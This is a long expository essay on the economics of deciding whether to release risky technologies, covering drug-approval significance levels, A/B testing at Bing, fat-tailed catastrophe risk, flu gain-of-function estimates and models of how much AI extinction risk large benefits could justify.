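Hoover and Siegler (2008), in *Sound and fury*, reply that everybody already accepts the distinction, and that they could not find any economist whom McCloskey cites as denying it. They also found that the two surveys had omitted about a fifth of the eligible papers. When they asked which passages had led to which scores, Ziliak told them no records of this existed.

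Hoover and Siegler defend significance testing on the grounds that the size of an estimate doesn't show how far to trust it. In the surveys, the share of papers marked down for treating significance as decisive rose from 70% in the 1980s to 82% in the 1990s. Hoover and Siegler point out that significance tests exist to help decide whether such a rise is real or random. This rise would be statistically significant, with a Z of about 2.5, if the papers were random samples, but no test could show that the scoring was consistent.

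Hoover and Siegler are right about the purpose of significance tests, but a release decision still needs a loss function, which sets out how bad each possible mistake would be. A researcher can publish an estimate and let readers judge whether it is large enough to matter, whereas a regulator has to approve or reject the drug, and either choice may be a serious mistake.

### Pricing the two mistakes in drug approval

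Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, assign a cost to each mistake and look for the significance level with the lowest expected cost. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, approves medicines in the United States. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explain the method in an earlier working paper with the same title.

They assume that a drug either works by a fixed amount or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. Approving a useless drug costs each patient c1, the harm from side effects. Rejecting a working drug costs each patient c2, the burden of the disease. Both are measures of lost health, and both come from the same formula, applied to American data for 2010:

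severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + number of people with the condition)

A year lived with a disability is weighted from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the last phase of cancer without medication has a weight of 0.519. The formula gives 0.07 for the harmful effects of medical treatment, which Montazerhodjat and Lo use as c1 for every drug. For c2, it gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

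If N patients have the disease and each group in the trial has n patients, the expected cost is

½ × (N × α × c1 + n × c1) + ½ × (N × β × c2 + n × γ × N × c2)

where α is the chance that a useless drug passes and β is the chance that a working drug fails. The terms with n are the costs of the trial itself. If the drug is useless, n people take it for nothing. If it works, a larger trial keeps everybody waiting longer. Montazerhodjat and Lo set γ so that every extra thousand patients per group costs 4% as much as rejecting the drug altogether.

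Lowering the critical value lets through more useless drugs and more working ones. At the best critical value, a drug that only just passes has an expected benefit equal to its expected harm. This is the break-even formula again, with c2 as the gain and c1 as the loss, so the regulator should approve a drug if the probability that it is useless, given the trial results, is below c2/(c1 + c2). The table gives this probability alongside the optimal significance levels in the 2015 paper.

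| Disease | Severity (c2) | Break-even probability that the drug is useless | Optimal significance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 91% | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 88% | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 87% | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 79% | 8.1% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 72% | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 59% | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 42% | 1.2% |
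| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 36% | 1.1% |

The optimal level is higher than the customary 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo studied, and lower for the other five. The final version of the paper gives optimal levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

At a significance level of 27.9%, more than a quarter of useless drugs for pancreatic cancer would pass. If half of all candidates work, about 22% of the approved drugs would be useless, compared with 3% under a conventional test with 80% power. But the conventional test rejects one working drug in five, while the optimal test rejects about one in eighty. A dying patient with no other treatment loses little by trying a drug that fails.

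These numbers are sensitive to the inputs. If the prior probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the optimal level rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. Another model, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, gives a recommended level of 6.3% for HIV drugs, partly because few new ones are in development, while Montazerhodjat and Lo's figure is 2.8%.

A more serious weakness is that Montazerhodjat and Lo's method adjusts the significance level for how bad the disease is, but not for how well the drug works. It sets c2 equal to the whole burden of the disease, as if a working drug removed all of it, and a drug that extends life by a few months does much less. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, the harm from rejecting it would be about 0.07 per patient, the same as the harm from side effects. The optimal level would then be close to the 4.5% they calculate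 for one type of viral pneumonia, which has a severity of 0.07 and a similarly small number of patients.

### Software experiments and rare large gains

Software companies can measure how well a change works before they release it to everyone. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a new one, then compares the results. *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that Microsoft's search engine was running more than 250 experiments on a typical day, and that the average user was in about 15 of them. Good ideas are hard to recognise beforehand. Slides by Dmitriev (2016) on experiments at Microsoft say that about a third of ideas helped, a third made no significant difference and a third did harm, and that the success rate was lower at Bing.

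The common rule is to release a change to all users if its effect is positive and statistically significant, typically at the 5% level. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) conclude that the best approach for a company seeking the largest total gain depends on whether most of that gain comes from typical ideas or from rare, very successful ones.

A 2018 draft of *A/B Testing* analyses 1,466 Bing experiments with an average of 19 million users each. Its main measure is the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. Staff valued a 1% improvement in this rate at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most changes did almost nothing, and the middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 percentage points. The best result was a gain of 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never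 happen if the effects followed a bell curve. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter that quotes the paper, reports that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains.

The researchers estimated a tail index of 1.15 for the success rate, after allowing for random measurement error. Taleb uses the same index in his example of a loss whose average is four times its median. The estimate has three practical consequences at Bing.

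The company should test more ideas, with fewer users for each. A small test can't detect a small improvement, but it can detect an enormous one, and the enormous ones contribute most of the gain. The researchers give a rough argument that the value of a small test with n users is proportional to n^((a - 1)/2), where a is the tail index. With an index of 1.15, a test with a tenth of the users keeps about 84% of the value. With an index of 5 it keeps 1%, so the company would do better to test a few promising ideas thoroughly. The better strategy changes at an index of 3, where value is proportional to the number of users. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that Bing could raise its expected gains by about 18% by running 20% more experiments with correspondingly smaller samples. It could run the extra experiments just by no longer screening out ideas before the test.

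The company should also decide whether to ship a change based on its expected value instead of its statistical significance. It can combine each result with the usual size of effects in earlier experiments, and ship if the updated estimate is positive on average. For an extremely large test, almost any positive result is enough, because a change with a true effect near zero does little damage if the company is wrong about it. For a very small test, the company should set a higher critical value than usual, since a moderately good result is probably luck.

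Finally, the company should expect less from a change than the test showed. Changes that pass a test tend to have been lucky, so their measured effects are too large on average. The adjustment is slight for a test with 50 million users and large for one with 5 million. The same bias affects medicines. Boston University's *FDA-Approved Cancer Drug Trials May Overestimate Effects* (2018) reports on research into cancer-drug approvals that rested on statistical significance.

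The rule needs adjusting if releasing a change is expensive. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) points out that the Bing model ignores implementation costs. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) gives the corrected rule, which is to release a change when its expected gain exceeds its cost. Similarly, Tripuraneni, Madeka and colleagues (2021) found that releasing changes to Amazon's supply chain on the basis of 5% significance was "far from optimal".

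The advice to run many small tests is less certain than the advice about shipping, because it makes sense only if the success rate is a good guide to what the company ultimately wants. Bing's engineers care more about two measures of long-run use, which barely change in a test of a few weeks. The estimated tail indices for those measures are about 4, which favours large tests.

### What a fixed test gives a regulator

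Microsoft bears most of the cost of its own mistakes and has little reason to deceive itself, whereas a drug company profits from approval whether or not the drug works. Suppose that a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. At a significance level of 2.5%, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to earn $25 million from approval, so the trial isn't worth running. At 27.9%, it can expect $279 million, which is far more than the trial costs. Regulators who relaxed the level could therefore attract more useless drugs, lowering the share of candidates that work. Montazerhodjat and Lo's calculation keeps that share at half for every level.

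A fixed level is also predictable. A company planning a years-long trial can work out its chance of success, and nobody can lobby for a lower threshold after seeing the results. In an expected-value calculation, every input can be disputed. A company would want a high prior probability of success and a high estimate of the disease's severity, and the jump from 27.9% to 51.2% shows how much such arguments could change the result.

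Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients and other interested groups could estimate how much harm each of the two errors does, while FDA officials alone make the decisions, so that no party can exploit the system. Regulators could also publish a level for each disease before any trial begins. That would keep most of the predictability while accounting for severity, although companies would still have a reason to influence the list.

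Fixed tests can also be manipulated. A company can make a trivial effect statistically significant by enrolling enough patients, or stop an experiment as soon as the result looks good. Technology companies commonly run A/B tests for whole weeks, partly to prevent this kind of early stopping.

### Where the analogy with other technologies fails

The drug and software calculations work because both fields have many similar cases to learn from. Bing's engineers can estimate how often a change has a large effect because they have tried more than a thousand. The losses are also limited. At worst, a drug kills patients who take it, and regulators can withdraw it before many more people do. Bing automatically shuts down experiments that badly damage its main measures, and a week of poor search results does a user little harm.

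Even at Bing, the method does not work for every measure. On one of the other short-run measures, results ranged from a loss of 13% to a gain of 5.9%, and the estimated tail index is 0.84. A distribution with an index below 1 has no finite average, so the expected value of an untested idea is undefined and the model cannot be used to decide how to test it. Someone deciding whether to run a new kind of collider or publish the recipe for a virus has no record of a thousand earlier attempts, and if the feared disaster happened, she could not reverse it and try another idea.

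## Estimating rare and very large harms

When a release could do a million times as much harm as good, the person deciding must judge whether the chance of disaster is above or below about one in a million, usually with little evidence. Minor accidents happen often enough that they can be counted, but the disaster that accounts for most of the expected harm may never have happened, and nobody knows exactly how bad it would be.

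In *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, Quiggin (2018) notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "extremely unlikely" for probabilities of up to 5%. By that standard, most dangers people insure against, including a car crash or an early death in any given year, are extremely unlikely. Quiggin attributes about half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes in this range. Economists have worked out much of the theory of rare and very large harms by studying climate change, although it isn't a release decision.

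### How the tail determines the average

In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a loss is larger than x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest possible loss and a is the tail index. The median loss is m × 2^(1/a). The average loss is m × a/(a - 1) if a is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. The table takes the smallest loss as 1.

| Tail index | Median loss | Average loss | Share of the average from the worst 1% of losses |
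|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 1.59 | 3 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 1.88 | 11 | 66% |
| 1.01 | 1.99 | 101 | 96% |
| 1 | 2 | infinite | undefined |

With an index of 1.1, the worst one in a thousand losses account for more than half of the average. A record of a thousand such accidents has more than a one in three chance of including none of these extreme losses, and its average will usually be too low. Even a million accidents may not be enough, because the worst one in a million losses account for 28% of the average.

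The average loss from real accidents can't be infinite, because no accident can kill more people than are alive. But when the tail is very heavy, this limit largely determines the average. Suppose the tail index is 0.5, the smallest accident kills one person and the largest possible one kills all 8 billion. The median accident then kills four people, and the average is about 179,000 deaths. Half of that average comes from a 1 in 89,000 chance that an accident kills everyone.

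The available evidence often fits both a heavy tail and a thin one. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) gives the example of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman fits both a Pareto distribution and a bell curve to the same two judgements, that this warming has a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

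| Warming of at least | Probability with a Pareto tail | Probability with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

For warming of 10°C, the probabilities differ by a factor of 20,000, and Weitzman admits that any such exercise is "little more than conjectural speculation". The damage from so much warming is just as uncertain. In a well-known model by the economist William Nordhaus, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19%. If this happened two centuries from now, the loss would be the same as if the economy had grown by 1.9% a year instead of 2%. Weitzman finds this loss implausibly small, although he adds that Nordhaus never meant the formula to be used for such high temperatures. The economist Robert Pindyck uses a formula in which the same warming reduces consumption by 91%.

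### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that heavy tails are almost unavoidable when people have to learn about a risk from limited data. Suppose future consumption growth follows a bell curve whose width people have to estimate from n observations. The true width might be larger than their estimate, so a forecast that accounts for this averages over many possible widths. The result is a Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has a tail like a Pareto distribution. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains heavy for any finite n.

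Weitzman combines this with the standard assumption that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. As disasters get worse, this value grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected value of securing a little more consumption for the future is infinite. This result, known as the dismal theorem, apparently implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the danger.

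Weitzman doesn't recommend giving up everything. He makes the result finite by setting a minimum level of consumption below which people die. He derives this minimum from how much money people accept for a small risk of death. If a life is worth 100 times a person's annual consumption, the minimum is about 1% of present consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth ten times as much per person, the minimum is 0.1%. A climate model would therefore have to include the loss of 99% or even 99.9% of consumption, which he said no existing model did.

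Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Its utility function implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the probability of a hit, even 10^-1,000,000. Even with a heavy tail, a simplified version of the theorem gives an infinite result only if people's risk aversion, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption rises as consumption falls, is greater than the tail index plus one.

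Nordhaus estimated the index from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of more than about 15% over ten years, he found an index of about 4.2, so risk aversion would have to be above 5.2. Pindyck gives the usual range for risk aversion as 1.5 to 4. But for collapses of more than 70%, Nordhaus's estimate is only about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, which lowers the threshold to 3.4, within the usual range. His data also describe countries that could trade with an intact outside world, so a global collapse might have a different tail.

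In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) objects that an extra unit of consumption may be extremely valuable to a starving society, but not infinitely so. He compares a heavy-tailed distribution of warming with a thin-tailed one, and assumes that the value of an extra unit stops rising once warming reaches a certain temperature. The table applies his formulas to several choices of that temperature, with the value of an extra unit today set at 1.

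| Warming at which the value stops rising | Consumption left at that point | Expected value, heavy tail | Expected value, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.8 | 12.6 |
| 15°C | 6% | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 100°C | 1% | 63.1 | 13.0 |
| never | none | infinite | 13.0 |

Any limit removes the infinity. If the limit is low, the thin-tailed distribution gives a stronger reason to prevent warming than the heavy-tailed one, because it makes moderately bad outcomes more likely. But with a heavy tail, the answer still varies by a factor of eight depending on a limit that nobody can observe. Weitzman anticipated this, writing that removing the infinity is easy but still leaves the result dependent on arbitrary limits.

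Weitzman argues that an estimate of expected harm can legitimately discount extreme outcomes only if there is strong prior knowledge that the total damage is limited. Such knowledge exists for most medicines but not for a virus that spreads by itself.

Pindyck also points out that a society faces many possible catastrophes at once. A society that would pay 10% of its income to avoid any one of twelve catastrophes can't pay 120% to avoid them all. Someone who demands extreme precautions against one danger has to consider what is left for the others.

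### What a clean record can prove

A technology may still be dangerous even if nothing has gone wrong so far, though people often cite that record in its defence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in n patients that its true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

If each release fails with probability p, the chance of n harmless releases in a row is (1 - p)^n. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 harmless releases, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, because a technology with that rate would produce 1,000 harmless releases in a row about one time in twenty.

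Together, this rule and the break-even probability give the number of harmless releases needed to show that a technology does good on average. That number is about 300 if a failure would do 100 times as much harm as a success does good, and about three million if it would do a million times as much.

Physicists have misread upper limits on risk. Dar's group put the risk of disaster from the RHIC collider at less than 2 in 100 million over ten years, and added that the collider would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent notes that this doesn't follow, because if the risk were as high as the limit allows, the expected number of disasters over that period would be one.

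The opposite mistake is to treat the upper limit as the best estimate. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the average estimate after 1,000 harmless releases is about 0.1%, a third of the limit. Another common starting assumption gives 0.05%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately cautious limits may backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends being "candid" rather than conservative about what is already known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each has worked 1,000 times without failing. Multiplying the three upper limits gives a risk 27 times as high as multiplying the three 0.1% estimates.

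The 3/n rule also assumes that every release has the same chance of failure and that failures are independent. Past technologies are good evidence about a new one only if the new one could fail in the same ways and on the same scale. A thousand uses under similar conditions may be closer to one independent test than to a thousand. For example, a search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java was widely used for nine years before somebody found a bug that appears only with very large lists.

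A long record can also stop being informative when conditions change. Weitzman notes that carbon dioxide stayed below 300 parts per million for 800,000 years, but had passed 390 by the time he wrote. The climate's behaviour within the old range is weak evidence of how it behaves far outside it. Harms that take decades to appear may be missing from the record of a recent technology.

The worst disasters would leave nobody to record them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom raised this problem for particle colliders. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however rare such planets were, so the Earth's survival alone cannot show that natural particle collisions are harmless. They instead used the age of the Earth relative to other planets as evidence, and concluded that the annual risk was below one in a trillion.

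### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When there is no record, experts may calculate a risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the experts' argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

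Suppose a safety report gives the risk of a disaster as one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the reported figure. The total would be almost the same if the report had given one in a trillion.

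Correcting for the chance that the argument behind an estimate is wrong hardly changes a large risk, but it can make the calculated number for a tiny risk irrelevant. With the same doubts about the argument, a calculated risk of 10% would become about 9.99%. A CERN physicist once put the probability that the Large Hadron Collider would create a dangerous black hole below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that an error in such an estimate is far more likely than the disaster.

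Flaws in scientific work are common enough to be a practical concern when estimating rare harms. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results it checked in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

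The Dar group's argument about RHIC had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error. Ord and colleagues also note that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom published their correction. The corrected risk estimate was still very low, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is real.

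The main uncertainty is therefore the probability of a disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what it is. A physicist who thinks a strangelet disaster is impossible for several separate reasons may choose 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, and the correction then almost vanishes. The formula shows what else a reader has to believe to accept a calculated risk, but it doesn't prove that the calculated figure is too low by any particular amount.

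Ord and colleagues answer the objection that an error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. That is possible, but a risk of one in a billion can't fall by much and could rise a great deal. To the objection that the problem can't be solved because no argument is ever certain, they reply that using independent arguments reduces the problem. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in this way, so that each would still offer some protection if the others failed.

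The remaining objection is that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works only for acts with no known route to disaster, so it doesn't apply to releasing a contagious virus.

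### Altered flu viruses

Some virologists alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, hoping to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. This is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing such work had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Their estimate of expected deaths ranged from 2,000 to 1.4 million per laboratory-year.

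Ron Fouchier, whose group in Rotterdam had made one of these viruses, replied in 2015 that an accident in his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His probability is at least three million times lower than the estimate he was answering. Even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people, his figure would imply fewer than 0.05 expected deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby disagree with Fouchier mainly about which accidents count as evidence. They multiplied the rate at which staff in American high-security laboratories had become infected by the chance that one infection would spread widely. Fouchier argued that this rate didn't apply to his laboratory, which had additional safeguards, such as vaccinated staff and special protective equipment. Multiplying the risk reductions from several safeguards gives a very small number, but the result is valid only if the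 safeguards fail independently. A worker who unknowingly carries the wrong sample might bypass several of them at once.

The model-error formula suggests that Fouchier's figure is too low even for someone who finds his argument convincing. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he has overlooked something important, and the risk would then be 1 in 10,000, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. The overall risk is about one in ten million per year, more than 3,000 times his figure. That would mean about two expected deaths a year if a pandemic killed 20 million people, and 140 if it killed 1.4 billion. Both numbers are much lower than most of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, so the quality of a laboratory's safeguards still makes a large difference.

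### Invented numbers and neglected benefits

An essay in Breakthrough Journal criticises discussion of "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will destroy humanity. Its authors, who have spent much of their careers disputing environmentalists' predictions of disaster, want people to examine how a catastrophe could actually happen and the assumptions behind seemingly precise numbers. They expect new risks and their remedies to resemble past ones more than people usually think.

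The essay also objects to using extinction as the standard. It discusses a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there aren't enough warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. Looking for a specific mechanism can therefore make some risks seem less likely and others more important.

The essay is right that a probability with no mechanism behind it is weak evidence, and that multiplying it by an enormous loss makes it look more authoritative than it is. But anyone who releases a technology because she expects it to do good on average is treating the chance of disaster as lower than the break-even probability, even if she refuses to name a figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers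 had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper argues that imprecise and disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also an option.

The same difficulty applies to benefits. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, argues that regulators increasingly study catastrophes but have no comparable method for studying their opposite, which she calls "wonders". Her examples include an effective covid-19 vaccine, a cure for cancer and the elimination of mosquito-borne diseases. She suggests that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, partly explains this neglect. As a result, governments may unknowingly prevent some wonders.

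Leaving out the best cases can change the sign of an expected value, as can leaving out the worst. A release with a likely gain of 10 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 20,000 has an expected value of about -10. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a gain of 20,000, the expected value is about +10. An analyst who uses a cautious upper limit for the chance of disaster but only the typical benefit therefore biases the result against release. However, she also needs evidence for the large benefit. A catastrophe that ends civilisation would also prevent all later benefits.

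### When the estimates are far apart

When credible experts disagree about a risk by a factor of thousands, a releaser can begin by comparing the whole range of estimates with the break-even probability. If every serious estimate is on the same side of it, the disagreement doesn't affect the sign of the expected effect, as in Clancy's comparison of ordinary pandemic deaths with the benefits of science.

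If experts' estimates of the chance of disaster differ, a decision-maker has to decide how much to trust each one. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 10 million, and she finds them equally credible. To calculate expected value, she should use the ordinary average of the two probabilities, which is about 1 in 2,000. A figure such as 1 in 100,000 would be too low, even though it is a hundred times lower than the high estimate and a hundred times higher than the low one.

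The low estimate has almost no influence on this average. If the second expert changed that estimate to one in a trillion, the average would still be about 1 in 2,000. The decision depends mainly on how likely the high estimate is to be right. If the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, she should release only if she thinks the high estimate has less than about a 10% chance of being correct. Investigating the high estimate is therefore more useful than refining the low one.

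An analyst can estimate the probability of a rare disaster by dividing the events that would lead to it into steps and looking for evidence about each. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the same model correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. They also recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and setting up one team to assess the risk and another to argue that it is real. These methods don't produce a precise probability, but they may rule out some of the possible values.

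Nordhaus describes a way to tell whether the remaining uncertainty matters. He imagines a planner deciding how far from a fault line people may build. She first considers only earthquakes that happen at least once a century and chooses 100 metres. Then she includes rarer earthquakes, those that happen once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000, and so on. If the best distance stops changing, she can stop. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the answer depends on events she knows almost nothing about. Someone deciding whether to release a technology can do the same with ever rarer disasters. If her decision keeps changing, a more detailed estimate of the common accidents won't help, and she needs evidence for an upper limit on the harm.

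## How much risk of extinction large benefits could justify

People who agree on every probability may still disagree about whether to release a technology because they value the outcomes differently. Suppose two people think an advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of making everyone ten times as rich. One thinks a life with ten times the income is worth twice as much as a life today, and the other thinks it is worth 5% more. If a life today is worth 1, releasing the AI is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the first person and 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945 to the second. Holding back is worth 1 to both, so the first would release the AI and the second would not.

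Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. Their answers range from about 1 in 100,000 to 97%, depending on their assumptions about value.

### How quickly extra income loses its value

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He asks how much risk a planner should accept if she wants the greatest total utility. His answer depends mainly on the shape of the utility function:

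u(c) = ū + c^(1-γ) / (1-γ)

Here c is a person's annual consumption and γ (gamma) is the curvature of utility, which Nordhaus and Pindyck call risk aversion. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half its previous level if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The formula would divide by zero when γ is 1, so economists use ū + log(c), called log utility, in that case.

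The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive, compared with a utility of zero for being dead. Jones derives it from what Americans will pay to lower their risk of death, which implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption of $40,000. He therefore sets the utility of a year of life at present consumption to 6, whatever the curvature.

| Consumption compared with today | Utility of a year, log utility | Utility of a year, γ = 2 | Utility of a year, γ = 3 |
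|---|---|---|---|
| same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.50 |
| 100 times | 10.61 | 6.99 | 6.50 |
| infinite | infinite | 7 | 6.5 |

With log utility, every tenfold rise in consumption adds 2.3 to utility, without limit. With a γ of 2, utility is bounded and in this case never exceeds 7. Even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now. People who already have 6 out of a possible 7 would gain little from more consumption compared with what they would lose by dying.

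### Jones's break-even probabilities

In the main version of the model, people face the whole risk of extinction once, when the AI goes into use. If they survive, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. Jones adds up the utility of everyone alive in each future year. After he allows for births, deaths and discounting, each year counts for about 2% less than the year before.

With a γ of 2, the future is worth 325 without the AI and 341.7 with it. Extinction would mean losing 325 and success would mean gaining 16.7, so the break-even probability of extinction is 16.7/(16.7 + 325), or 4.9%. With log utility, the future is worth 350 without the AI and 550 with it, so the break-even probability is 200/550, or 36%. The table shows Jones's own results, in which a γ of 1.01 stands in for log utility.

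| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

The columns with infinite consumption describe a singularity, in which growth is so fast that consumption becomes infinite. If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption brings infinite utility, and the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing. If γ is 2, a singularity is barely better than 10% growth, because both bring people close to maximum utility.

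Longer lives raise the break-even probability far more than higher incomes do when utility is bounded. If the AI also halved the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years. An extra year of life is worth at least 6 however rich people are, so unlike an extra dollar, it doesn't lose value as they get richer. Jones describes extinction risk and lower mortality as "in the same units", since both change how many years people live.

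The model also implies that poorer people should accept a higher risk of extinction than richer people. With a γ of 2 and no change in mortality, a person who consumes half the American average breaks even at a 10% risk, and one who consumes twice the average breaks even at 2.4%.

In a simpler version, the planner chooses how many years to run the AI, and each year brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of extinction. She should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10. That value starts at 6. Under log utility, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the value reaches 10, so she runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, so she stops after four and a half years and accepts a chance of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the threshold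 falls to 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so she never switches the AI on.

Jones's later slides, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), summarize these results as a 33% risk under log utility and "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. The "2% or less" figure fits a γ of 3, but at a γ of 2 both versions of his model give 4% to 5%.

### Growth without AI, and the value of a year of life

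The simpler version assumes that the economy stops growing whenever the AI is off. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, lets it grow at 2% a year, so less growth is lost by doing without the AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total risk accepted falls from about 31% to 14%. With a γ of 2 or 3, the planner never switches the AI on.

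Houlden also lets the planner pause before using the AI to make it safer. His original results favoured a pause only if safety improved quickly and either utility had little curvature or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had returned local optima instead of the best pause overall. The corrected results show that a pause is worthwhile in some cases that his table had missed.

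*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) calculates much lower break-even probabilities than Jones. It compares an economy that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI has taken over the important decisions. In the AI economy, growth reaches 30% a year if the AI's goals are compatible with human welfare, and everyone dies immediately if they aren't. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% under log utility, but only 0.28% when the curvature of utility is 1.5. The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.0028%, apparently a misreading of the probability 0.0028 in its table as a percentage.

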